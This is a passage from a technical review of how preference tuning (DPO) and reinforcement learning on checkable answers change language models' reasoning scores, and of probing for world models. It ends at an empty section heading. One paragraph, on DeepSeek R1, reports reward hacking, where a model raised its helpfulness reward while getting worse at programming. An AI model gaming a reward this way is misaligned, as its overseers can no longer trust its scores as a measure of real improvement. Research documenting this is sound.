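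*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar sequence in much more detail. Its Think models write long reasoning before they answer. The supervised fine-tuning stage used about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning traces from two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The Think models could therefore already reason at length before they were trained on preference pairs.

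The preference stage used 200,000 pairs. For every prompt, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. Neither people nor an AI judge compared the answers. About a fifth of the prompts were about mathematics or code. The final stage was reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Answers to most of these were checked automatically, but an AI judge scored answers to general chat prompts.

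The table shows how the seven-billion-parameter model changed. OMEGA is a mathematics test, ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
| OMEGA | 37.8 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
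| Big-Bench Hard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 86.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO produced almost all of the gain on LiveCodeBench and about five of the seven points gained on AIME 2025, but less than a third of the gain on ZebraLogic. It also lowered the MATH score by two points, but the final stage more than reversed that loss.

These changes are mostly larger than the random variation between runs. Each score is the average of three runs, and Ettinger and colleagues found a typical standard deviation between runs of about 0.3 points on MATH and LiveCodeBench and 0.6 on ZebraLogic. The fall on MATH is therefore probably real, but it did not recur in the 32-billion-parameter model, whose MATH score went from 95.6 to 95.9 after DPO. That model gained 4.5 points on AIME 2025, 4.0 on ZebraLogic and 6.1 on LiveCodeBench, so the improvements on other benchmarks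 were not limited to one model size.

### What DPO added to Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the preferred answers alone could explain these gains, using a development version of the smaller model. They trained one copy to imitate Qwen3 32B's answers and another, through DPO, to prefer those answers to Qwen3 0.6B's.

| Training | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
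| Starting model | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 |

Training the model to imitate the examples lowered its score on all ten tests. The researchers suspect it had already trained on better ones. Training it to prefer the examples over much weaker answers still helped, as expected from earlier work on learning from weak pairs.

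This is weaker evidence than those earlier experiments in one respect. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same ten tests, well above Olmo's 70.3, so DPO may have passed on methods from a stronger reasoner that imitation failed to transfer. That explanation is less likely for the best of the earlier experiments, where the model whose answers were preferred was worse at GSM8K than the model being trained.

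A second comparison tested whether RLVR would have produced the same improvement without DPO. It used the same ten tests. The models trained with RLVR received 1,000 steps of it.

| Stages | Average | AIME 2025 | ZebraLogic | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
| SFT, RLVR | 71.9 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 70.7 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 60.6 | 75.1 |
| SFT, DPO, RLVR | 74.1 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 73.4 |

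DPO followed by RLVR gave the best average, 2.2 points above RLVR alone, but the benefit of starting from DPO depended on the test. RLVR alone scored very slightly higher on ZebraLogic and IFEval. On OMEGA, which closely matched some of the RLVR training problems, models with and without DPO ended up with similar scores. DPO without RLVR was best on LiveCodeBench. These are single runs, and the model that went through both stages also had more training in total.

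Ettinger and colleagues go further and argue that DPO extended the range of problems the model could solve, which would mean that it created an ability. Their evidence is that pass@k on AIME was higher after DPO at every k up to 32. This is some of the most direct evidence for creation from any released model, but 32 attempts are too few to show whether the model could already solve those problems before DPO. If a model solves a problem in 1% of attempts before DPO and 5% afterwards, its chance of at least one success in 32 attempts rises from 28% to 81%, even though it could already solve the problem.

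The Olmo 3 Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, gained more from DPO. DPO raised the seven-billion-parameter version's MATH score from 65.1 to 79.6, and RLVR then raised it to 87.3. Its AIME 2025 score rose from 7.2 to 20.4 after DPO and to 32.5 after RLVR. The models' preference data combined the same kind of strong-and-weak pairs with pairs chosen by an AI judge.

The Instruct model's AIME score nearly tripled after DPO, largely because it started low. The Think model, built from the same base model, scored 57.6 after only supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces, far above the Instruct model's score after DPO. The Instruct gain therefore fits elicitation better than the creation of a new ability.

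### Preference tuning as the last stage

Other developers left preference training until the end. DeepSeek R1's last round of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues used preference rewards only in the final 400. They found that more training on these rewards could lead to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. They needed preference rewards mainly for open-ended requests, since programs could check mathematics and code.

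*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open training recipe with a similar division. Its eight stages begin with supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, code and instruction following, and then three stages of training in tool use. RLHF comes last, to improve open-ended answers that have no strict checker.

Preference tuning can still raise reasoning scores after supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes two models from a Swiss public project, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that went through both stages and then DPO. The smaller model is particularly informative because it learned only from its own answers during DPO. It wrote 12 answers to each of about 243,000 prompts, and an AI judge scored them for helpfulness. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a preference pair, and the model was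 updated on each batch before it wrote the next.

Choosing the best and worst of 12 answers takes at most about seven bits, so the judge's choices over the whole run contained at most about 214 kilobytes of information. No stronger model supplied solutions to copy. The larger model first trained on a fixed set of pairs drawn from 24 other models, because starting with its own answers had made its responses short and brittle.

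The table gives scores with the models' optional thinking mode switched off. ACPBench tests planning, and GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of the GSM8K test.

| Test | 8B: SFT | 8B: RLVR | 8B: DPO | 70B: SFT | 70B: RLVR | 70B: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 35.2 | 39.7 | 44.6 | 38.0 | 45.8 | 52.8 |
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 84.8 |
| GSM8K-Platinum | 76.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 | 84.6 | 87.1 | 83.3 |
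| ACPBench | 26.1 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 38.3 | 49.7 | 63.6 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 67.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | 29.7 | 31.2 | 32.8 | 32.1 | 31.2 |

DPO raised MATH scores by 4.9 points in the smaller model and 7.0 in the larger, after both had been trained on mathematics with RLVR. The gains also carried over to thinking mode, although the DPO training was done only with thinking off.

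Much of this was probably elicitation. The smaller model's average score on knowledge tests rose by 13 points during the same stage. Training on a judge's choices among a model's own answers can hardly teach it that many facts, so the model must have become better at using or presenting what it had already learned. The same could be true of its mathematics.

The larger model had more obvious faults to correct. After RLVR, 10.6% of its outputs were degenerate, and its average answer on three chat tests had shrunk from 367 tokens to 253. DPO reduced the degenerate outputs to 3.3%, and the first round of DPO lengthened the chat answers to 495 tokens. With thinking mode off, a longer answer gives the model more room to work through a problem, so some of the gain on MATH may have come from undoing side effects of RLVR.

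Some scores fell. The larger model lost 8.5 points on Big-Bench Hard, and about ten with thinking mode on, so the drop is probably not due to chance. Its GSM8K score hardly changed, but its GSM8K-Platinum score fell by 3.8 points even though the two tests share most of their problems, so small differences on either test are weak evidence.

The gains were also smaller on tests that the developers had not consulted during development. DPO raised the average on the development tests by 5.5 points for the smaller model and 5.9 for the larger, but on six held-out tests it added only 2.4 and 0.7. The held-out tests covered different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. The developers may also have partly tuned their recipe to the development tests.

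*EngGPT2* (2026) reports another large gain on a mathematics contest. Its model scored 47% on AIME 2026 before supervised fine-tuning, 53% after it, and 70% after a stage called APO, probably short for anchored preference optimization, a relative of DPO. These scores fit 14, 16 and 21 correct answers out of 30, so the last stage may have added only five correct answers. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning added 0.3 points and APO added 6.6.

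### Why a stage's gain is hard to interpret

The gain at each stage depends on how long the developers train. When Ettinger and colleagues first released Olmo 3 Think 32B, DPO had added 4.5 points on AIME 2025 and 750 steps of reinforcement learning had added 1.8. They later extended the reinforcement learning to 2,300 steps, which raised its contribution to 7.4 points, and the model was still improving when they ran out of computing time. A comparison at the first release would therefore have wrongly suggested that DPO could add more than reinforcement learning.

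The data also differ. In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning used about eleven times as many examples as DPO, with different prompts and different models writing the answers. A gain after DPO could come from the new prompts, the text of the answers or the contrast within each pair, and a table of scores can't show which. The imitation test rules out the explanation that the preferred answers were just good examples to copy, but few developers publish such a test.

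The order of the training stages also affects the result, because each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. Olmo 3 Think 7B already scored 94.4 on MATH when DPO began, so it could gain very little there. If preference tuning had come before supervised fine-tuning, it might have received credit for improvements that supervised fine-tuning made instead. In Apertus, DPO came after RLVR and had RLVR's side effects to repair.

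*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing five training sequences that all begin with supervised fine-tuning. One stops there, one adds DPO, one adds reinforcement learning, and two add both in opposite orders. The study concerns values, but the same design would suit reasoning. Olmo 3's comparison covers all of these sequences except RLVR before DPO, the order used for Apertus. Comparing Olmo 3 with Apertus doesn't fill the gap, because the two projects started from different base models and used different data.

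Even models in one family may be trained differently. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), three sizes of the same model went through reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. Two other sizes had no reinforcement learning, and the smallest had no supervised fine-tuning. A difference between two of these models could therefore come from their size or their training.

No such tables exist for most of the strongest models. Xu and colleagues note that the most capable systems are available only through their owners' interfaces, and that even the strongest downloadable models usually come without their training data or recipes. They say fully open models are increasingly rare because development has become so complex and expensive. Outsiders therefore can't repeat OpenAI's published before-and-after comparison of GPT-4 for most current leading models.

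## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers as a comparison

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) helps test whether small datasets keep preference tuning from improving reasoning. Like preference tuning, it uses little data and gives at most one bit of feedback per attempt, but it rewards correct answers instead of preferred ones. If small datasets were the obstacle, RLVR should also fail to improve reasoning.

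### One problem and two million attempts

In the most extreme test, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small Alibaba model pretrained on a lot of mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on the 500-problem MATH subset rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, and its average on six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. Training on 1,209 problems, including the one about the sail, gave 73.6% and 35.9%. Training on most of the other single problems they tried raised the MATH score by about 30 points.

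The model already set up the equations for the sail problem correctly and had trouble only with the last step, taking the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The answer key gave 12.8, as did 6.3% of the model's attempts before training. The key therefore supplied only about four bits of new information, compared with up to 77 kilobytes in InstructGPT's rankings. If the amount of information in the labels limited how much a model could improve, the model should have barely improved in this experiment.

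The model did, however, make 1,024 attempts at the sail problem in every training step, or almost two million over the longest run. It got the problem right nearly every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. Wang and colleagues think the scores kept rising because the training objective also rewarded varied output, which led to occasional mistakes that the model could still learn from. Towards the end, its answers to the sail problem became multilingual gibberish mixed with correct working, while its answers to the test problems remained normal.

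Much of the gain came from presenting answers in a form the grading program could read. When the researchers rewarded any answer it could read, right or wrong, the MATH score still rose to 65.4%, which accounts for about 29 of the 37 points. Before training, about 40% of the model's answers ended in repetition, which could prevent the program from finding a final answer. The rest of the gain is more likely to reflect better reasoning. It also seems to depend on practising several steps, because training on the cube root alone gave the same 65.4%.

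A larger model from the same family improved almost as much from prompting alone as from training. Putting the sail problem and a model-written solution in the prompt raised its MATH score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after RLVR on that problem. One worked example can hardly teach competition mathematics, so most of the gain from prompting must come from ability the model already had.

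Llama 3.2 3B gained much less. Its MATH score rose from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem and to only 43.2% after training on all 1,209 problems, so a shortage of training problems did not limit its gain.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a similar contrast with eight randomly chosen problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved for about 300 steps before its training reward levelled off, and gained 29.7 points on the MATH subset. Llama 3.2 3B levelled off after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. It learned the eight problems faster but generalised less to new ones, and it needed at least 512 problems to improve substantially. Qwen models also needed more data on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text.

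Llama often reached the right answer through steps that didn't support it. Rahman and colleagues corrected this by fine-tuning a base Llama model on written-out reasoning before RLVR, and further pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect. The amount of data reinforcement learning needs therefore depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

### Whether RLVR adds abilities

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR), using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was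 about nine percentage points higher for a 32-billion-parameter base model than for its trained version.

Lucky guesses could produce this result, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had sound solutions to five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly. The programming tests are also almost impossible to pass by guessing. This is good evidence that the base models could solve the problems rather than just guess the answers.

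Training can lose solutions because of how the usual algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates its updates. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts at one problem, and each attempt gets a weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar r$ the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. With rewards of 1 and 0, if one attempt in eight is right, it gets a weight of about 2.6 and the others get −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

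*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) uses this gap to explain why rare solutions disappear. If the model solves a problem with probability $w$, a group of $G$ attempts contains no correct one with probability $(1-w)^G$. With a 1% success rate and groups of eight, that probability is 92.3%. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model's output less varied, so the rare solution may vanish before it has been rewarded enough.

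This loss comes from training on a limited number of attempts, not from the training objective. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and $\beta$ at 0.1, the ideal solution to the RLHF objective would raise a 1% success rate to 99.6%. Zhou reduced the loss by keeping the model close to its base version on problems where eight base-model attempts had all failed, which improved scores with both one attempt and many.

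RLVR can also produce gains on problems that the base model already solves fairly often. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each, it solved all 29 at least once. It was right in 23.5% of single attempts, so the problems were not very hard for it. A correct answer after training is therefore weak evidence of a new ability, but this result doesn't rule out new abilities on harder problems.

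Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. *ProRL* (2025) reached this conclusion for long training runs. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, instead tried to get a model to solve very hard problems often enough to earn rewards. They sampled the model 256 times per problem and picked 10 problems it rarely solved and 10 that it just failed to solve. They fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. They did this three times, testing what the model could solve at the start of each round.

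Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The effect of ordinary RLVR varied widely. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7% but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's on the MATH subset from 73.6% to 55.4%.

The curriculum gain can't all be credited to reinforcement learning, because the teacher's solutions supplied outside information. Yue and colleagues had also found that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Some of the starting scores also look too low. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason solved none of the AIME 2024 problems in one attempt and only 15.2% of the MATH subset. A short limit on answers, or something else in the test, may have kept models from finishing, so part of the gain could come from learning to finish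 in time.

### How more reliable steps can look like a new ability

A small improvement in accuracy on single steps can greatly increase a model's chance of solving a long problem. If a problem takes twenty steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets each one right independently with probability $s$, its chance of solving the problem is $s^{20}$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
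|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in $10^{20}$ | practically never |
| 60% | 0.004% | 0.9% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 18% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 95% |
| 95% | 36% | practically always |

If training raised $s$ from 10% to 95%, any practical pass@k test would show a new ability. But the model could already take every correct step, and training only made each one 9.5 times as probable. Whether training created an ability or made an existing one reliable depends partly on whether we define ability as solving whole problems or taking single steps.

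RLVR could not achieve this by training the model on the twenty-step problem, because no attempt would earn a reward. But the same model would solve a two-step problem once in a hundred attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If this training also made its steps more reliable on longer problems, the model would gradually become able to solve them. This is one reason to train on problems of increasing difficulty.

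Checking work has a similar effect. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the twenty-step problem in 12% of attempts. If it learns to notice and repair half of its mistakes, it gets each step right 95% of the time and its success rate triples to 36%. These figures are only illustrative, since real steps differ in difficulty and their errors are often related. Because differences in per-step reliability compound, pass@256 is a crude test of capability. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time looks incapable and one at 80% looks capable, although both can take all the same steps.

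### Borrowed tokens and opening words

Researchers have tried to locate the gain from RLVR by replacing a few of the base model's tokens while it writes. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, ran Qwen3-4B-Base alongside its RLVR-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the answer, but wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token instead. They replaced about 4% of tokens this way.

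| What wrote the answer | AIME problems solved in one attempt | Share of the RLVR gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | – |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model with the trained model's token at about 4% of positions | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The base model can therefore carry out most of the reasoning once something steers it at a small number of points. However, 4% of an answer averaging about 6,200 tokens is still some 250 choices, all made by the trained model. When the researchers kept the "Alright" opening but inserted the base model's own most probable token at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting words such as "Wait" also failed to reproduce the gain from the later choices. The trained model evidently made useful choices about which step to take next, or when to stop and check,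 that the base model would not have made by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR only makes the base model's most probable answers more probable. They used power sampling, which has that effect because it draws answers in proportion to a power of their original probability. On the MATH subset, it raised the base model's score from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for the trained model. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement. RLVR must therefore also raise some less probable choices above others, as a reward for correctness should.

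The borrowed tokens also preserved more variety. When each had 256 attempts per problem, the combined system solved 67.5% of the AIME problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. However, the combined system has to run two models at once.

In another study, the opening accounted for nearly all of the gain. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of the base model's answer. For Olmo-3-7B, starting with a full stop and a blank line, then "Okay", raised the score on the MATH subset from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with RLVR directly from the base model. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright" and a comma raised the score from 72% to 87%.

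They found these openings without an answer key. They took 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, sampled 16 continuations of each on 30 problems, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. RLVR itself increased the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65. Answers with the cue were longer, but length doesn't explain the result, because some other openings led to answers about twice as long and scored below the base model without a cue.

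It is unclear why an opening recovered so much more in this study than in Zhang and colleagues' work, but the amount of reinforcement learning may be part of the reason. Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained their Qwen model for 300 steps on MATH, while Zhang and colleagues used a model from step 460 of training on a different set of about 17,000 problems. Longer training may change more of the later choices.

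Changes inside the network support that explanation. Du and colleagues broke the activity of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into features, which are patterns that people can often interpret. After a short run of RLVR, the features that had grown strongest marked arithmetic signs, line breaks and the boundaries between steps. Adding these features to the base model's activity raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's 17.5%. The share of correct answers in any format changed much less. That share rose from 30.0% to 40.8% when the researchers then trained the model for another 2,000 steps, so its mathematics did improve, but more slowly than its formatting.

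### Experiments that control pretraining

If an opening word can bring out reasoning, the model must have learned to associate that word with reasoning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues could trace this association in Olmo because its developers have published its training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data, which the model trains on after the main stage of pretraining. The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint.

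With the original data, the model scored 2.4% on the MATH subset when its answers started with "Chicken", and it might invent a problem about chicken nuggets. With the edited data, the same opening gave 37.2%, close to the 38.3% from "Okay". In another version, the researchers also put "Okay" before questions in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

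This is strong evidence that next-token training determined what the cue did. It also complicates the claim that reasoning comes from pretraining, because what now counts as pretraining includes worked reasoning that another model wrote. A base model trained this way has learned to imitate long solutions before any reinforcement learning, and in that respect it is more like a model after supervised fine-tuning than like GPT-3.

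Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about 20% of them mathematics, and started RLVR from checkpoints saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the model's GSM8K score from about 2% to 18%, although some runs from the earliest checkpoints failed to improve. By 10 billion tokens, RLVR alone matched supervised fine-tuning followed by RLVR, even though the model had never trained on solutions to those practice problems.

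RLVR raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started from a base checkpoint. When supervised fine-tuning came first, pass@32 rose during fine-tuning and then fell slightly during RLVR. Bansal and colleagues conclude that RLVR can help a model find new lines of reasoning and that the narrowing others have reported comes from the fine-tuning before it. Yue and colleagues found narrowing without prior fine-tuning, but often only at $k$ above 32, and their base models had far more pretraining. The two results are therefore compatible, because a model that has seen little mathematics has room to gain at every $k$, while one that already solves most of the problems occasionally can mainly become more reliable.

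Pretraining content affected the gain from RLVR more than model size did. RLVR was less effective on MATH than on GSM8K. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining increased the gain substantially, whereas making the model four times as large raised its starting score but not the gain. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RLVR also generally scored higher after it. The experiments used small models on school and competition mathematics, so the relative importance of pretraining content and model size could be different at the scale of current systems.

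### What carries over to preference tuning

RLVR shows that having few labels does not by itself prevent a large improvement in reasoning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that RLHF and RLVR differ mainly in what the reward means, so the same applies to preference tuning.

Preference labels could probably produce some of the same small changes. If labellers preferred answers that begin with reasoning about the problem, DPO would make those openings more likely. With Olmo, that change alone might recover most of the gain on MATH. But labellers who prefer short, direct answers would have the opposite effect.

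The effect of label errors depends on their pattern. When Wang, Yang and colleagues gave 60% of their 1,209 problems random wrong answers, the model still reached 71.8% on the MATH subset, compared with 73.6% with the original answers. The model seldom produces the same wrong answer as a random key, so it is seldom rewarded for an error. In the single-problem experiment, they changed the key to 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gave, and the score was only 57.0%, compared with 64.4% for a key so far off that no attempt ever matched it. A human labeller's plausible mistake is more like the key of 4, because the model can repeat the mistake and be rewarded each time.

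Tolerance of random errors also depends on pretraining. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, Llama did clearly worse on mathematics, and Qwen on graph puzzles, once half of the answer key was wrong. Preference labels are therefore most likely to help with reasoning that the model already does fairly well.

The volume of practice carries over least to preference fine-tuning. A program can check two million attempts at the sail problem by the same standard. People can't label that many answers, and if a reward model replaces them, the language model learns to exploit its flaws, as DeepSeek found with R1. DPO on a fixed set of pairs gives the model no new attempts, although a stronger model's answers in those pairs may extend what it can solve, as imitation does.

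A direct test would train copies of one base model on the same problems with the same number of attempts. The only difference would be whether a program scored the answers or a reward model fitted to human preferences did. Bhaskar and colleagues came closest to this, but their two runs used different prompts.

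## Whether preference tuning improves a world model

Another conclusion of the argument from scarce labels is that a coherent world model must come from pretraining. Mathematics scores are weak evidence for or against this claim, so it needs separate tests.

Tuning could improve a model's answers about the world in two ways. In the earlier example of a ball that travels to Leeds in a van, the network's internal activity may already track the ball even if its answer is muddled or evasive. Tuning then only has to improve the reporting. If the network loses track of the ball when the van leaves, tuning has to improve the world model itself. Either change would raise the model's score on questions about the ball.

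### Two kinds of test

Researchers can test for a world model by examining the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They train a probe, a small separate model, to predict a fact, such as the ball's location, from these activations. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain that information. The network may still not use it, so researchers also alter the activations and check whether the output changes to match.

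The other kind of test looks only at behaviour. In a simple world such as a board game, the current state determines what can happen next, however the players got there. Let $q(s)$ be the true state after a sequence of events $s$, and $L(s)$ the set of continuations that the model accepts as possible. A coherent model satisfies

$$L(s_1)=L(s_2)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad q(s_1)=q(s_2)$$

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this into two scores. Compression measures how often the model treats two routes to the same state alike. Distinction measures how well it identifies continuations that are possible in one state but not in another.

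Both scores test several steps ahead, because checking only the next step can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, although it has no information about the board.

### World models learned from prediction alone

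The best-known evidence that prediction can build a world model comes from Othello, a board game in which players flip the opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game. Its training data contained only lists of moves, not the rules or the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this accuracy. The researchers also picked one of the four possible opening moves and excluded every game that began with it from training, and the error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

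A probe could read the board from the network's activations, misclassifying only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, the network's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that the network was using this representation.

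Simple linear probes failed, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later got them to work by labelling each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. A failed probe may only mean that the researchers labelled the state differently from how the network represents it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that all of them learned the board layout.

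Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in base Llama 2 models. They ran the names of about 40,000 places through each model and trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. On places left out of training, the probe for the 70-billion-parameter model explained 91% of the variation in location. Other probes on the same model explained 84% of the variation in historical figures' death dates, but only 36% of the variation in location within New York City, where many of the places were obscure.

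The model might represent only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. They scored each prediction by the share of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing would give 50%. This error rose from 7% to 16% for the missing countries. The probe usually put them in the right direction relative to other places but not at the right coordinates. This is fairly good evidence of a map, although Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a world model also has to represent how things change.

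### Accurate predictions without a coherent world model

Learning to predict doesn't always give a model a coherent world model. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions between the 4,580 intersections on their map of Manhattan, with start and end points taken from real taxi rides. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random routes.

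| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% |
| Random | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

All three models did very well on the older tests but often treated two routes to the same intersection differently. When the researchers drew the map implied by the third model's directions, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Correct directions with random errors added at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so random mistakes alone do not explain the flaws in the model's map.

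This incoherence caused practical failures. The first model produced a valid route for 99% of trips. When the researchers forced it to take the legal turn it rated least likely 1% of the time, that share fell to 66%, and at 10% it fell to 6%. The model trained on random routes still produced valid routes for 93% of trips with detours at half of its turns.

The third model had the most data, but the variety of that data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The second model had 14 times as many tokens as the first but was no more coherent overall. Similarly, Othello-GPT scored 98% on compression after training on random games, while a version trained on about 110,000 championship games scored 0%. The content of the pretraining data can therefore determine whether a coherent world model forms. The network's design also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World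 Models* (2025) found that adding layers helped substantially on the taxi task, while widening them hardly helped.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on a small number of examples to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which should have been easy if it already represented masses and distances.

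Its force predictions were poor. A program that searched for the formula that best fitted them found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave a simple model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

The model could have predicted orbits from their geometry without calculating forces, so failing this test alone doesn't prove that it lacked a world model. But it also did badly when the researchers fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities. This may be because next-token training rewards a model only for distinctions that affect its predictions. When the researchers fine-tuned Othello models to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still allowed exactly the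 same legal next moves as the real ones.

None of the models in these main experiments had been preference-tuned, but both of Vafa and colleagues' studies also included a small test of chatbots, all of which are now old. In the first, GPT-4 solved every puzzle about how three people were seated when the clues fixed the answer, but it scored only 21% on compression. In the second, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were given a planet's positions and ten force values, without being told that these were forces, and mostly failed to predict the rest. Within one system the force depends only on distance, so even one value is enough to calculate the rest with Newton's law. Later training had evidently not made these models' answers coherent on such tasks, but neither test included the models' base versions, so the tests don't show whether that training helped.

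### Inside a model before and after tuning

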